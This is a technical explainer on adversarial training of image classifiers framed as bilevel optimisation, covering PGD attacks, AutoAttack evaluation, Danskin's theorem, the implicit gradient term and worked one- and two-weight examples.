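# Adversarial training as a bilevel problem: learning classifier weights against perturbations that respond to them

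## What is adversarial training, and what does it mean to put the perturbation in a lower-level problem?

Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers, most often neural networks that sort images into classes, harder to fool. During training, the network sees inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes and learns to label them correctly anyway. The method responds to a weakness that became widely known around 2013. A change too slight for a person to notice can switch a neural network's answer, even when the network classified the original image correctly. Ordinary testing does not reveal this weakness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple attack that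 changes each image in a single step.

The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change, written $\delta$, is the adversarial perturbation. The size of $\delta$ must be limited, because an attacker who could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would show nothing about the classifier. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. Suppose the classifier correctly assigns an input $x$ to class $y$. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid input (for images, all values lie between 0 and 1), it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ (the budget) of $x$, and the classifier gives its highest score to some class other than $y$.

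For images, the most common measure of distance is the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets all the colour values change simultaneously, each by at most eight levels. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the allowed perturbations fill a box in 3,072 dimensions.

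Perturbation budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their numbers alone. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models, and those for CIFAR-10 face a budget of either 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the Euclidean budget is tighter for changes spread over the whole image, even though 0.5 is the larger number.

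### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average of a training loss $\ell_{\text{tr}}$ small. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

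The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation of one example that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low even under these worst-case perturbations. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory in the 1940s. They are appealing because a small inner maximum for an image guarantees that the loss on that image stays small under every allowed perturbation, whatever method an attacker uses to find one.

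The guarantee holds only if someone has really found the inner maximum, and for a neural network nobody can do that exactly at any useful scale, because the loss is not concave in $\delta$ and has many separate peaks. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is the standard approximation. It repeats the update

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\big(\delta^{k} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x+\delta^{k}, y)\big),$$

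where $\mathcal{C}$ is the allowed set, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the projection onto $\mathcal{C}$. One round goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the current perturbed image. It tells, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by $\alpha$ in that direction. In the maximum norm a small move costs as much budget as a large one elsewhere in the image, so there is no reason to hold back on values with small gradients.
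3. Project, which means going to the nearest point of $\mathcal{C}$. For the maximum norm this is just clipping, one value at a time, to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and again wherever the altered pixel would leave the range from 0 to 1.

The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss, hence "descent" in the name. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2, from a random starting point in the box. Suppose one colour value starts 3 above its original value and its gradient stays positive. Three steps raise this offset to 5, 7 and 9, but 9 exceeds $\epsilon$, so the projection sets it back to 8. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack that fooled the MNIST network, is the same method with one step of length $\epsilon$ from the unaltered image.

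Once the attack has produced $\delta$, training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at $x+\delta$ and updates the weights as usual. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a weight update with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times the computation of an ordinary one.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD approximates the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and running it until the loss stopped rising. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that one run of PGD finds a peak about as high as any that gradients will lead to, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, were more worried, because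 when $\delta$ falls short of the true maximiser, the resulting weight gradient may even point against the one that the true maximiser would give, and training can then cycle instead of converging.

### The perturbation as a lower-level problem

A bilevel optimisation problem is one optimisation problem with another nested inside it. In the general form that Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, set out,

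$$\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} f(u, v^*(u)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^*(u) \in \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} g(u, v).$$

The upper-level solver chooses only $u$, and $v$ must solve the lower-level problem for that $u$. The functions $f$ and $g$ may be quite different.

In adversarial training the upper-level variable is the weights and the lower-level variable is the perturbation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write it as

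$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, \delta).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the attack objective, which the attacker minimises. Both $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ and $\delta^*$ depend on $x$ and $y$, so each training example has its own lower-level problem. Setting $\ell_{\text{atk}} = -\ell_{\text{tr}}$ recovers the min-max problem, since minimising the negative of a loss is the same as maximising the loss. Any other choice gives the attacker a goal other than maximising the training loss. The notation also shows that $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$, which can add another term, called the implicit term, to the weight gradient.

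Using an equals sign in front of the arg min assumes that the attacker has a single best perturbation. In the min-max case, ties don't matter because all the attacker's best perturbations result in the same training loss. When the attacker and classifier have separate objectives, two perturbations can be equally good for the attacker but result in different losses for the classifier, so the problem is incomplete until it specifies which one the attacker picks.

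Game theorists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The learner leads by committing to weights, and the attacker responds to them. The learner can only anticipate that response and choose weights for which it does little damage. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) defend this order of play with the example of spam, where the filter is already running when the spammer rewrites the message. For image classifiers, the follower during training is code that simulates an attacker who may or may not appear after the model goes into use.

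The formulation comes from the spam example. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, gave the learner and the sender of emails separate cost functions and described the result as a bilevel problem with an upper-level and a lower-level objective. They objected to min-max models because these assume an adversary whose only aim is to hurt the learner. A fraudster wants money, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, so a learner that assumes pure malice may be too pessimistic. They also rejected models in which both sides move at once, because these assume the adversary knows nothing about the filter, whereas a real adversary can probe it. In a recent version of this game, from *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), a learner commits to a linear predictor and a data provider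 then shifts the features in its own interest.

After 2017, most research on deep networks treated adversarial training as a min-max problem, but some of it was bilevel in substance. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues still called it a minimax problem, but they trained a second network to produce the perturbations. In their formula the classifier's weights minimise a loss that depends on the solution of that network's own maximisation problem, which makes the problem bilevel. Three years later Zhang and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was "the first work that makes a rigorous connection" between adversarial defence and bilevel optimisation. As worded, that claim is hard to reconcile with Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper, which has both levels, a theorem that reduces the game to a single-level problem and a method for solving it. The claim is easier to accept if it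 is limited to neural networks with a hard limit on the perturbation, the case for which Zhang and colleagues derived the implicit gradient. Brückner and Scheffer worked with generalised linear models and an unrestricted lower level.

Adversarial training learns the weights and the perturbations jointly only in the sense that each depends on the other. Minimising $\ell_{\text{tr}}$ over both $\theta$ and $\delta$ would yield perturbations that help the classifier, which is the opposite of an attack. In the standard procedure, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, the training loop draws a small batch of examples, computes a fresh $\delta$ for each against the current weights, updates the weights once, and discards the perturbations. By the time the same image is drawn again, the weights have changed, so the old $\delta$ no longer solves the lower-level problem. Training therefore keeps only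 $\theta$, unless the attacker is a learned network with parameters of its own.

### Objective, limit and algorithm

The loss that the attacker minimises, the set of perturbations available to it, and the procedure that searches this set are separate parts of adversarial training. People often conflate them when they treat "bilevel training" and "PGD training at a fixed budget" as mutually exclusive.

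The bilevel form allows the attacker's loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ to differ from $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$, but does not specify how large the perturbation may be. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, rewrites a strictly zero-sum problem in bilevel form. The problem is unchanged, but writing the attacker's and defender's objectives separately makes it easier to see that each may need a different surrogate for the number of errors.

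A bilevel formulation can keep the same perturbation budget as min-max training. Zhang and colleagues trained with maximum-norm limits of 8/255 and 16/255, the same kind of limit used in min-max training. Brückner and Scheffer set no fixed limit and instead penalized their data generator in proportion to the square of the distance it moved the data. Leaving the perturbation's size open is therefore a modelling choice in some bilevel methods, while many others fix a limit in advance.

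PGD can be used in bilevel problems as well as min-max ones. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) treats adversarial training as a bilevel problem with a fixed maximum-norm budget and uses PGD to solve the lower level. Its upper-level method needs only the perturbations that PGD returns, not the attack objective or its gradients. It estimates how the attacker responds by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the returned perturbation changes.

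The distinction between objective and algorithm can blur, because an algorithm that stops early on one problem may solve another exactly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a popular one-step shortcut exactly solves a simplified lower-level problem, in which a linear function and a quadratic penalty replace the attack objective. Still, to know what a method called "bilevel" has changed, one has to check the loss, the budget and the solver separately.

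### Measuring accuracy under attack

Adversarially trained classifiers are evaluated on both standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 87.3%. At the same budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The weights were identical in all these tests, and robust accuracy fell because the stronger attacks found harmful perturbations that the weaker ones had missed.

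Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can fail on an image even though another perturbation would fool the network. A weak attack gives a loose bound, and more steps do not always tighten the bound. Croce and Hein trace failures of PGD partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is nearly certain of the true class, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that the gradients had vanished in almost every coordinate, which made PGD useless. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack was enough to reveal a much lower robust accuracy.

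Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and can query the classifier up to 5,000 times. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models it fell by more than 10%.

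This record made AutoAttack the common way to measure robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on it because evaluation was so "error-prone" that papers tended to overestimate robustness. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models on that leaderboard at 8/255, Bunzel finds that standard accuracy averages 87.49% and robust accuracy averages 53.44%.

Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it too can overestimate robustness. The second-ranked model on the RobustBench leaderboard for this budget scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the first-ranked model's 73.71%. The second-ranked model contains an operator that interferes with gradients, and an attack that works around this operator lowers the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

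## When does the bilevel form change what the classifier is trained to do?

For a single training example, the bilevel form comes down to one function of the weights, the training loss once the attacker has responded:

$$F(\theta) = \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)).$$

The notation omits the image and label because they stay fixed. The attack objective affects $F$ by determining which perturbation the classifier trains on and how that perturbation changes with the weights. The standard training loop treats the perturbation as a constant when it computes the weight gradient. This is usually harmless in min-max training, but with other attack objectives it can lead to the wrong weights.

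### The full weight gradient

Suppose the weights change slightly. The network now gives different scores to the same altered image, and the attacker also alters the image differently. The chain rule adds up the two effects:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*)}_{\text{direct term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*)}_{\text{implicit term}}.$$

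The implicit gradient $d\delta^*/d\theta$ is a matrix with one row for each input value and one column for each weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with ten million weights, it has about 31 billion entries, so practical methods compute its product with a vector without forming the matrix.

The matrix may not exist. In their 2023 tutorial, Zhang and colleagues point out that the implicit gradient requires fairly strong assumptions, for example that the lower-level objective is strongly convex in the lower-level variable (it curves upwards everywhere and so has a single minimum). A neural network's loss does not have this shape as a function of its input. The formula therefore applies where the attacker's best response is unique and changes smoothly with the weights.

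### Danskin's theorem

In the min-max case, $F$ is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, \delta).$$

John Danskin proved in the 1960s how to differentiate such a function. The theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify adversarial training, requires the allowed set $\mathcal{C}$ to be compact (for perturbations, closed and bounded), and the loss to have a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

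$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^{\top} \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, \delta).$$

If there is only one maximiser $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, \delta^*).$$

This is only the direct term. The theorem does not require the loss to be concave in $\delta$, $\delta^*$ to have a derivative, or $\delta^*$ to lie strictly inside the budget.

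When there is a single maximiser, the proof is short. Suppose the weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta + h$, and let $\delta_h$ be a best perturbation at the new weights.

1. The attacker could have kept the old perturbation, so $\phi(\theta+h) \ge \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta+h, \delta^*)$. The robust loss therefore changes by at least $\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta+h,\delta^*) - \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*)$.
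2. The new perturbation was already available at the old weights, so $\phi(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta_h)$. The robust loss therefore changes by at most $\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta+h,\delta_h) - \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta_h)$.
3. As $h$ shrinks, $\delta_h$ approaches $\delta^*$, because no other perturbation attains the maximum. Both bounds then have the same slope, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*)$, and $\phi$ must share it.

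Both inequalities rely on the attacker maximising the same loss that the defender minimises. An attacker with a different objective might pass over an available perturbation that would have caused a higher training loss, so neither bound holds.

### Does a budget bring the implicit term back?

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues dispute this for attacks with a budget. They agree that the implicit term vanishes when the attack is unconstrained. The best perturbation is then a stationary point, where $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}} = 0$, and because $\ell_{\text{atk}} = -\ell_{\text{tr}}$, the factor $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}$ in the implicit term is also zero. Under a budget, the best perturbation may lie on the boundary of the allowed set, where the training loss would still rise if the attacker could go further. The factor is then nonzero, so they conclude that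 the implicit term "cannot be omitted in general". The 2023 tutorial, which shares four of its six authors with that paper, treats the term as negligible in min-max problems but gives the argument only for an unconstrained attacker.

There is reason to doubt the appendix. When $\ell_{\text{atk}} = -\ell_{\text{tr}}$, the bilevel problem is the min-max problem, as both Zhang and colleagues and *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) note. The two problems therefore assign the same loss to every choice of weights, so they have the same gradient. Danskin's theorem gives that gradient without an implicit term, with or without a perturbation budget.

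The equations in the paper's other appendix lead to the same result. Write the limits on the perturbation as $B\delta \le b$, with one row for each upper or lower bound on a colour value. Let $B_0$ and $b_0$ contain only the active constraints, which $\delta^*$ reaches exactly. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints, then require

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta^*) + B_0^{\top}\lambda^* = 0, \qquad B_0\,\delta^* = b_0,$$

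where the multipliers $\lambda^* \ge 0$ measure how hard the attacker pushes against each active limit. Zhang and colleagues write these conditions for the simplified attack objective of their own method, but they hold for any smooth objective. If the same constraints stay active when the weights move slightly, both sides of $B_0\,\delta^*(\theta) = b_0$ can be differentiated in $\theta$. The right-hand side is constant, so

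$$\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} B_0^{\top} = 0.$$

Now set $\ell_{\text{atk}} = -\ell_{\text{tr}}$. The first condition becomes $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}} = B_0^{\top}\lambda^*$, and the implicit term is

$$\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}} = \left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} B_0^{\top}\lambda^* = 0.$$

The product can be zero even when neither factor is. With the maximum norm, we can check this one colour value at a time. If a value is at its limit, the loss may still have a slope there, but the value stays the same when the weights change slightly. If a value is short of its limit, it can move, but the loss has no slope in that direction, because otherwise the attacker would have gone further.

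For example, when $\theta = 1$, the loss $\theta\delta_1 - (\delta_2 - 0.1\theta)^2$, with $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ each between −0.25 and 0.25, has its worst perturbation at $(0.25,\, 0.1)$. There, the loss has gradient $(1, 0)$ in $\delta$, and the worst perturbation moves at a rate of $(0, 0.1)$ as $\theta$ grows. Both vectors are nonzero, but their dot product is zero. The dot product is also zero for a Euclidean budget when the worst perturbation lies on the sphere $\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon$, because the loss gradient points straight outwards and the perturbation can only move along the surface.

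So the appendix is right that $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}$ need not vanish under a budget, but wrong to infer that the implicit term survives. This derivation does have conditions:

- The perturbation must satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. A local maximum is enough for the term to vanish, but the direct gradient then describes the loss at that local maximum and not necessarily the true worst case.
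- The response $\delta^*(\theta)$ must be differentiable, with the same constraints active on both sides of $\theta$. Danskin's theorem does not need this, so a change in the active set does no harm in min-max training as long as the maximiser is unique.
- The limits must not depend on the weights.

An example in the 2023 tutorial shows why the limits on the perturbation must be independent of the weights. Zhang and colleagues take two exactly opposed objectives, with an upper-level loss of $\theta^2 - \theta\delta - \delta^2$ in the present notation, and require $\delta = \theta$. They use the example to show that a constraint linking the two levels can make an easy problem hard, but it also has a nonzero implicit term. The loss after the response is $-\theta^2$, with derivative $-2\theta$. The direct term, $2\theta - \delta = \theta$, has the wrong sign, and adding the implicit term, $-3\theta$,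 gives the correct derivative. A limit on how far the perturbation may move the network's internal features would also depend on the weights, unlike a budget of 8/255 around each image.

Real networks also violate the smoothness assumption. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, make the loss non-differentiable at some points. They expect no trouble in practice because these points have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen point is almost never one of them. But an attack searches for a maximum instead of choosing a point at random, and the maximum can be at a non-differentiable point. For example, the loss $-|\delta-\theta|$ has its maximum at $\delta = \theta$ for every $\theta$, where it has no gradient. How often this happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

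### When the implicit term matters

When the limits on the perturbation are fixed, the argument fails if the attacker's objective isn't the opposite of the defender's loss, or if the perturbation doesn't solve the attacker's problem.

In *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (2020), Ablin, Peyré and Moreau compare ways of differentiating through a lower-level problem. When both levels share an objective, the direct term, which holds the lower-level solution fixed, approaches the true gradient as that solution improves. They observe that when the objectives differ, the direct term does not estimate the true gradient, because the lower-level solution is not a stationary point of the upper-level objective. Running the attack for longer doesn't help, since the direct term omits part of the gradient even at the exact $\delta^*$.

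Two different objectives can have the same optimal perturbation. With two classes, the logistic loss always rises as the score of the true class falls relative to the other. An attacker who minimises that score difference therefore chooses the same perturbation as one who maximises the loss, and the implicit term is zero. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* pairs a cross-entropy defender with an attacker who maximises the negative margin. With more than two classes, those objectives can rank perturbations differently.

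A budget can also keep an attacker with a different objective from responding to small weight changes. If every colour value is firmly at its limit, the perturbation doesn't move, so the implicit gradient is zero whatever the attacker's objective. Under a maximum-norm budget, only values that stop short of their limits contribute to the implicit term.

Even then, the bilevel form can change what the classifier learns, because the attacker may choose a corner of the box other than the one that maximises the training loss. It can also make $F$ discontinuous. When the weights pass through a tie between two corners with different training losses, the attacker switches corners and the training loss jumps. The gradient does not capture this jump, with or without an implicit term. In min-max training, such a switch causes at most a kink in the loss.

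An attacker who starts from $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$ may still end up solving a different problem if the attack is regularised or linearised. With a penalty on the size of the perturbation, the attacker stops where the penalty would grow faster than the loss. At that point $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}$ is not zero, even for values well inside the budget. Similarly, maximising a linear approximation of the loss generally does not maximise the loss itself. The fast training method of Zhang and colleagues uses both the penalty and the approximation, so its implicit term can be nonzero. Their reason for including the term in that method is sound, although the appendix's claim about the exact min-max problem is wrong.

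If the defender's objective also includes the penalty, with the opposite sign, the game is zero-sum again and the implicit term disappears. The penalty does not depend directly on $\theta$, so including it leaves the direct gradient unchanged. Training that ignores the implicit term therefore follows the exact gradient of a different objective, which counts the attacker's penalty as a gain for the defender.

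PGD with a few steps generally returns a perturbation $\delta_K$ that falls short of the maximizer $\delta^*$. Ablin and colleagues bound the resulting gradient error for smooth problems with a unique solution away from any boundary. If $e$ is the distance between $\delta_K$ and $\delta^*$, the error of the direct gradient is at most proportional to $e$. Adding an implicit term computed from second derivatives reduces the error to order $e^2$, but requires solving a linear system with as many unknowns as the perturbation has entries. Differentiating through the attack's steps gives an error between these two. When gradient descent on a strongly convex objective shrinks $e$ by a factor $\kappa$ per step, the error after $t$ steps is of order $\kappa^t$ for the direct gradient, $t\kappa^{2t}$ for differentiation through the steps and $\kappa^{2t}$ with the implicit term. In one least-squares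 problem, differentiating through $t$ steps gives exactly the direct gradient after $2t$ steps.

These rates don't transfer directly to PGD on images, which has a budget, many local maxima and a sign operation. The sign function is flat wherever it has a derivative, so differentiating through sign-based steps shows no response to small weight changes, even though the perturbation changes abruptly whenever a sign flips. But an inaccurate attack still gives an inaccurate weight gradient. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the same warning as Jiang and colleagues about substantially suboptimal perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to PGD training for this reason, but observes that such training still produces good robustness against the type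 of perturbation it used. Inexact attacks can be addressed with an implicit term or with more attack steps, and in min-max training more steps remove the need for the term.

### One weight, two attackers

A classifier with a single weight shows how much the implicit term can matter. It gives an input $x$ the score $wx$ and predicts the class $+1$ when the score is positive. There is one training example, $x = 1$ with label $y = +1$. The robust margin is the score after the attack,

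$$m = w(1+\delta^*),$$

and the training loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The weight starts at $w = 1$.

If the attacker has a fixed budget of 0.25, the worst perturbation for any positive weight is $\delta^* = -0.25$. At a weight of 1, this lowers the score to 0.75. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is then $-1/(1+e^{0.75}) = -0.3208$, and the direct derivative of the margin with respect to the weight is $1+\delta^* = 0.75$. The direct gradient is their product, −0.2406. The attacker would gain from a larger perturbation, but the budget keeps $\delta^*$ at −0.25 when the weight changes slightly, so the implicit term is 0.

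Now remove the budget and make the attacker pay for the size of the perturbation. The attacker minimises

$$w(1+\delta) + 2\delta^2.$$

Setting the derivative $w + 4\delta$ to zero gives $\delta^* = -w/4$. At $w = 1$ this is again −0.25, so the altered input, the loss and the direct gradient are the same as before. But this attacker's perturbation changes with the weight at a rate of $d\delta^*/dw = -0.25$, and the loss has a slope of −0.3208 in $\delta$. The implicit term is their product, +0.0802, and the full gradient is −0.1604. A training loop that uses only the perturbed example computes the same gradient for both attackers, although the correct gradient for the second is a third smaller in magnitude.

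The gap widens as training continues. Under the fixed budget, the robust margin is $0.75w$, so a larger weight always increases it. Against the attacker penalized for perturbing the input, the margin is $w - w^2/4$, which peaks at $w = 2$ and then falls. A larger weight raises the score of the unaltered input, but it also makes each unit of perturbation more damaging, so the attacker uses a larger perturbation.

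| Weight | Perturbation | Robust margin | Loss | Direct term | Implicit term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.387 | −0.2406 | +0.0802 | −0.1604 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.313 | −0.1345 | +0.1345 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.387 | −0.0802 | +0.2406 | +0.1604 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | +0.5000 | +0.5000 |

Gradient descent with the full gradient stops at $w = 2$. Without the implicit term, the gradient is still negative there, so training continues to $w = 4$. At that point the attacker's perturbation cancels the whole input, so the margin is 0 and the classifier can't distinguish the classes. Training stops there because the gradient without the implicit term is zero, although the loss has risen to 0.693, higher than at the start.

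The point $w = 4$ is the optimum of another game. If the defender received the attacker's cost of $2\delta^2$ as a bonus, the quantity to maximise would be

$$w(1+\delta^*) + 2(\delta^*)^2 = w - \frac{w^2}{8},$$

which peaks at $w = 4$. The direct term leads to a classifier that makes attacks expensive, with no regard for whether they succeed.

An active constraint can put a kink in the training loss, as happens when the attacker has both the cost and the budget of 0.25. Below $w = 1$, the attacker chooses the perturbation $-w/4$, which changes with the weight. Above $w = 1$, the budget binds, so the perturbation stays at −0.25 and the implicit term is zero. The full gradient therefore jumps from −0.1604 to −0.2406 as $w$ rises past 1, even though the attacker has a single best perturbation at every weight. Min-max training cannot produce such a kink because, by Danskin's theorem, the robust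 loss is differentiable wherever the worst perturbation is unique.

### Several equally bad perturbations

When several perturbations attain the same maximum loss, $\delta^*(\theta)$ may have no derivative, and the robust loss generally has no single gradient. No implicit term can fix this problem in min-max training. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless state, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that stepping against the weight gradient computed at any one of these perturbations lowers the robust loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero.

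Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Let $h$ be the weight gradient at one worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues correctly proved that the robust loss rises along $+h$, at a rate of at least $\|h\|^2$, but then concluded that it falls along $-h$. That step holds for a differentiable function, whose slopes in opposite directions have opposite signs. When several perturbations tie for worst, however, Danskin's formula takes the maximum slope over all of them separately for each direction, so the loss can rise along both $+h$ and $-h$.

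The simplest counterexample appears in a set of slides by one of the paper's authors, Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. The largest value of $\theta\delta$ for $\delta$ between −1 and 1 is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ attains the maximum. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, but stepping to a negative $\theta$ raises $|\theta|$. One might object that $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the loss. Adding a second weight answers this. Let

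$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\,(\theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2) = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|.$$

At $\theta_2 = 0$, the perturbation $\delta = 1$ gives the gradient $(1, 2)$. A gradient descent step of size $t$ changes $\theta_1$ by $-t$ and $\theta_2$ by $-2t$, so the robust loss changes by $-t + 4t = 3t$. The loss therefore rises for every positive step size, as Latorre and colleagues say can happen, even though lowering $\theta_1$ alone would reduce it.

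Ties can do this only when the gradients for the tied perturbations point against each other. The one-weight classifier with a fixed budget has a tie at $w = 0$, where the input doesn't affect the score and every perturbation therefore gives the same loss. The gradients for the different perturbations are all negative, ranging from −0.625 to −0.375, so increasing the weight lowers the robust loss whichever perturbation the attack returns.

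It is less clear whether exact ties are common in real networks. Cevher shows that perturbations found from different starting points remain a clear distance apart while their losses concentrate around one value, and concludes that they are "typically not unique". Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their restarts. But these losses are only similar, and if one perturbation gives even a slightly higher loss than all the others, the direct gradient is again correct for a small enough step. In the two-weight example, starting at $\theta_2 = 0.01$ breaks the tie, but a step against the gradient lowers the loss only if $t$ is below about 0.013. A larger step overshoots the kink and raises the loss. Near-ties can therefore cause the same failure at ordinary learning rates.

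The remedy is to use several perturbations together. A subgradient generalises the gradient to functions with kinks. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, as used in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), the subgradients of the robust loss are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the perturbations that maximise the loss. If the shortest of these averages isn't zero, its negative is the direction of steepest descent. In the two-weight example, the gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ average to $(1, 0)$, and stepping against that average lowers the loss.

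Latorre and colleagues build their method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as taking a finite number of adversarial examples for the same input, computing the weight gradient at each, and finding the best combination of these gradients with nonnegative coefficients that sum to one. This requires considerably more computation, because each input needs several attacks and several weight gradients.

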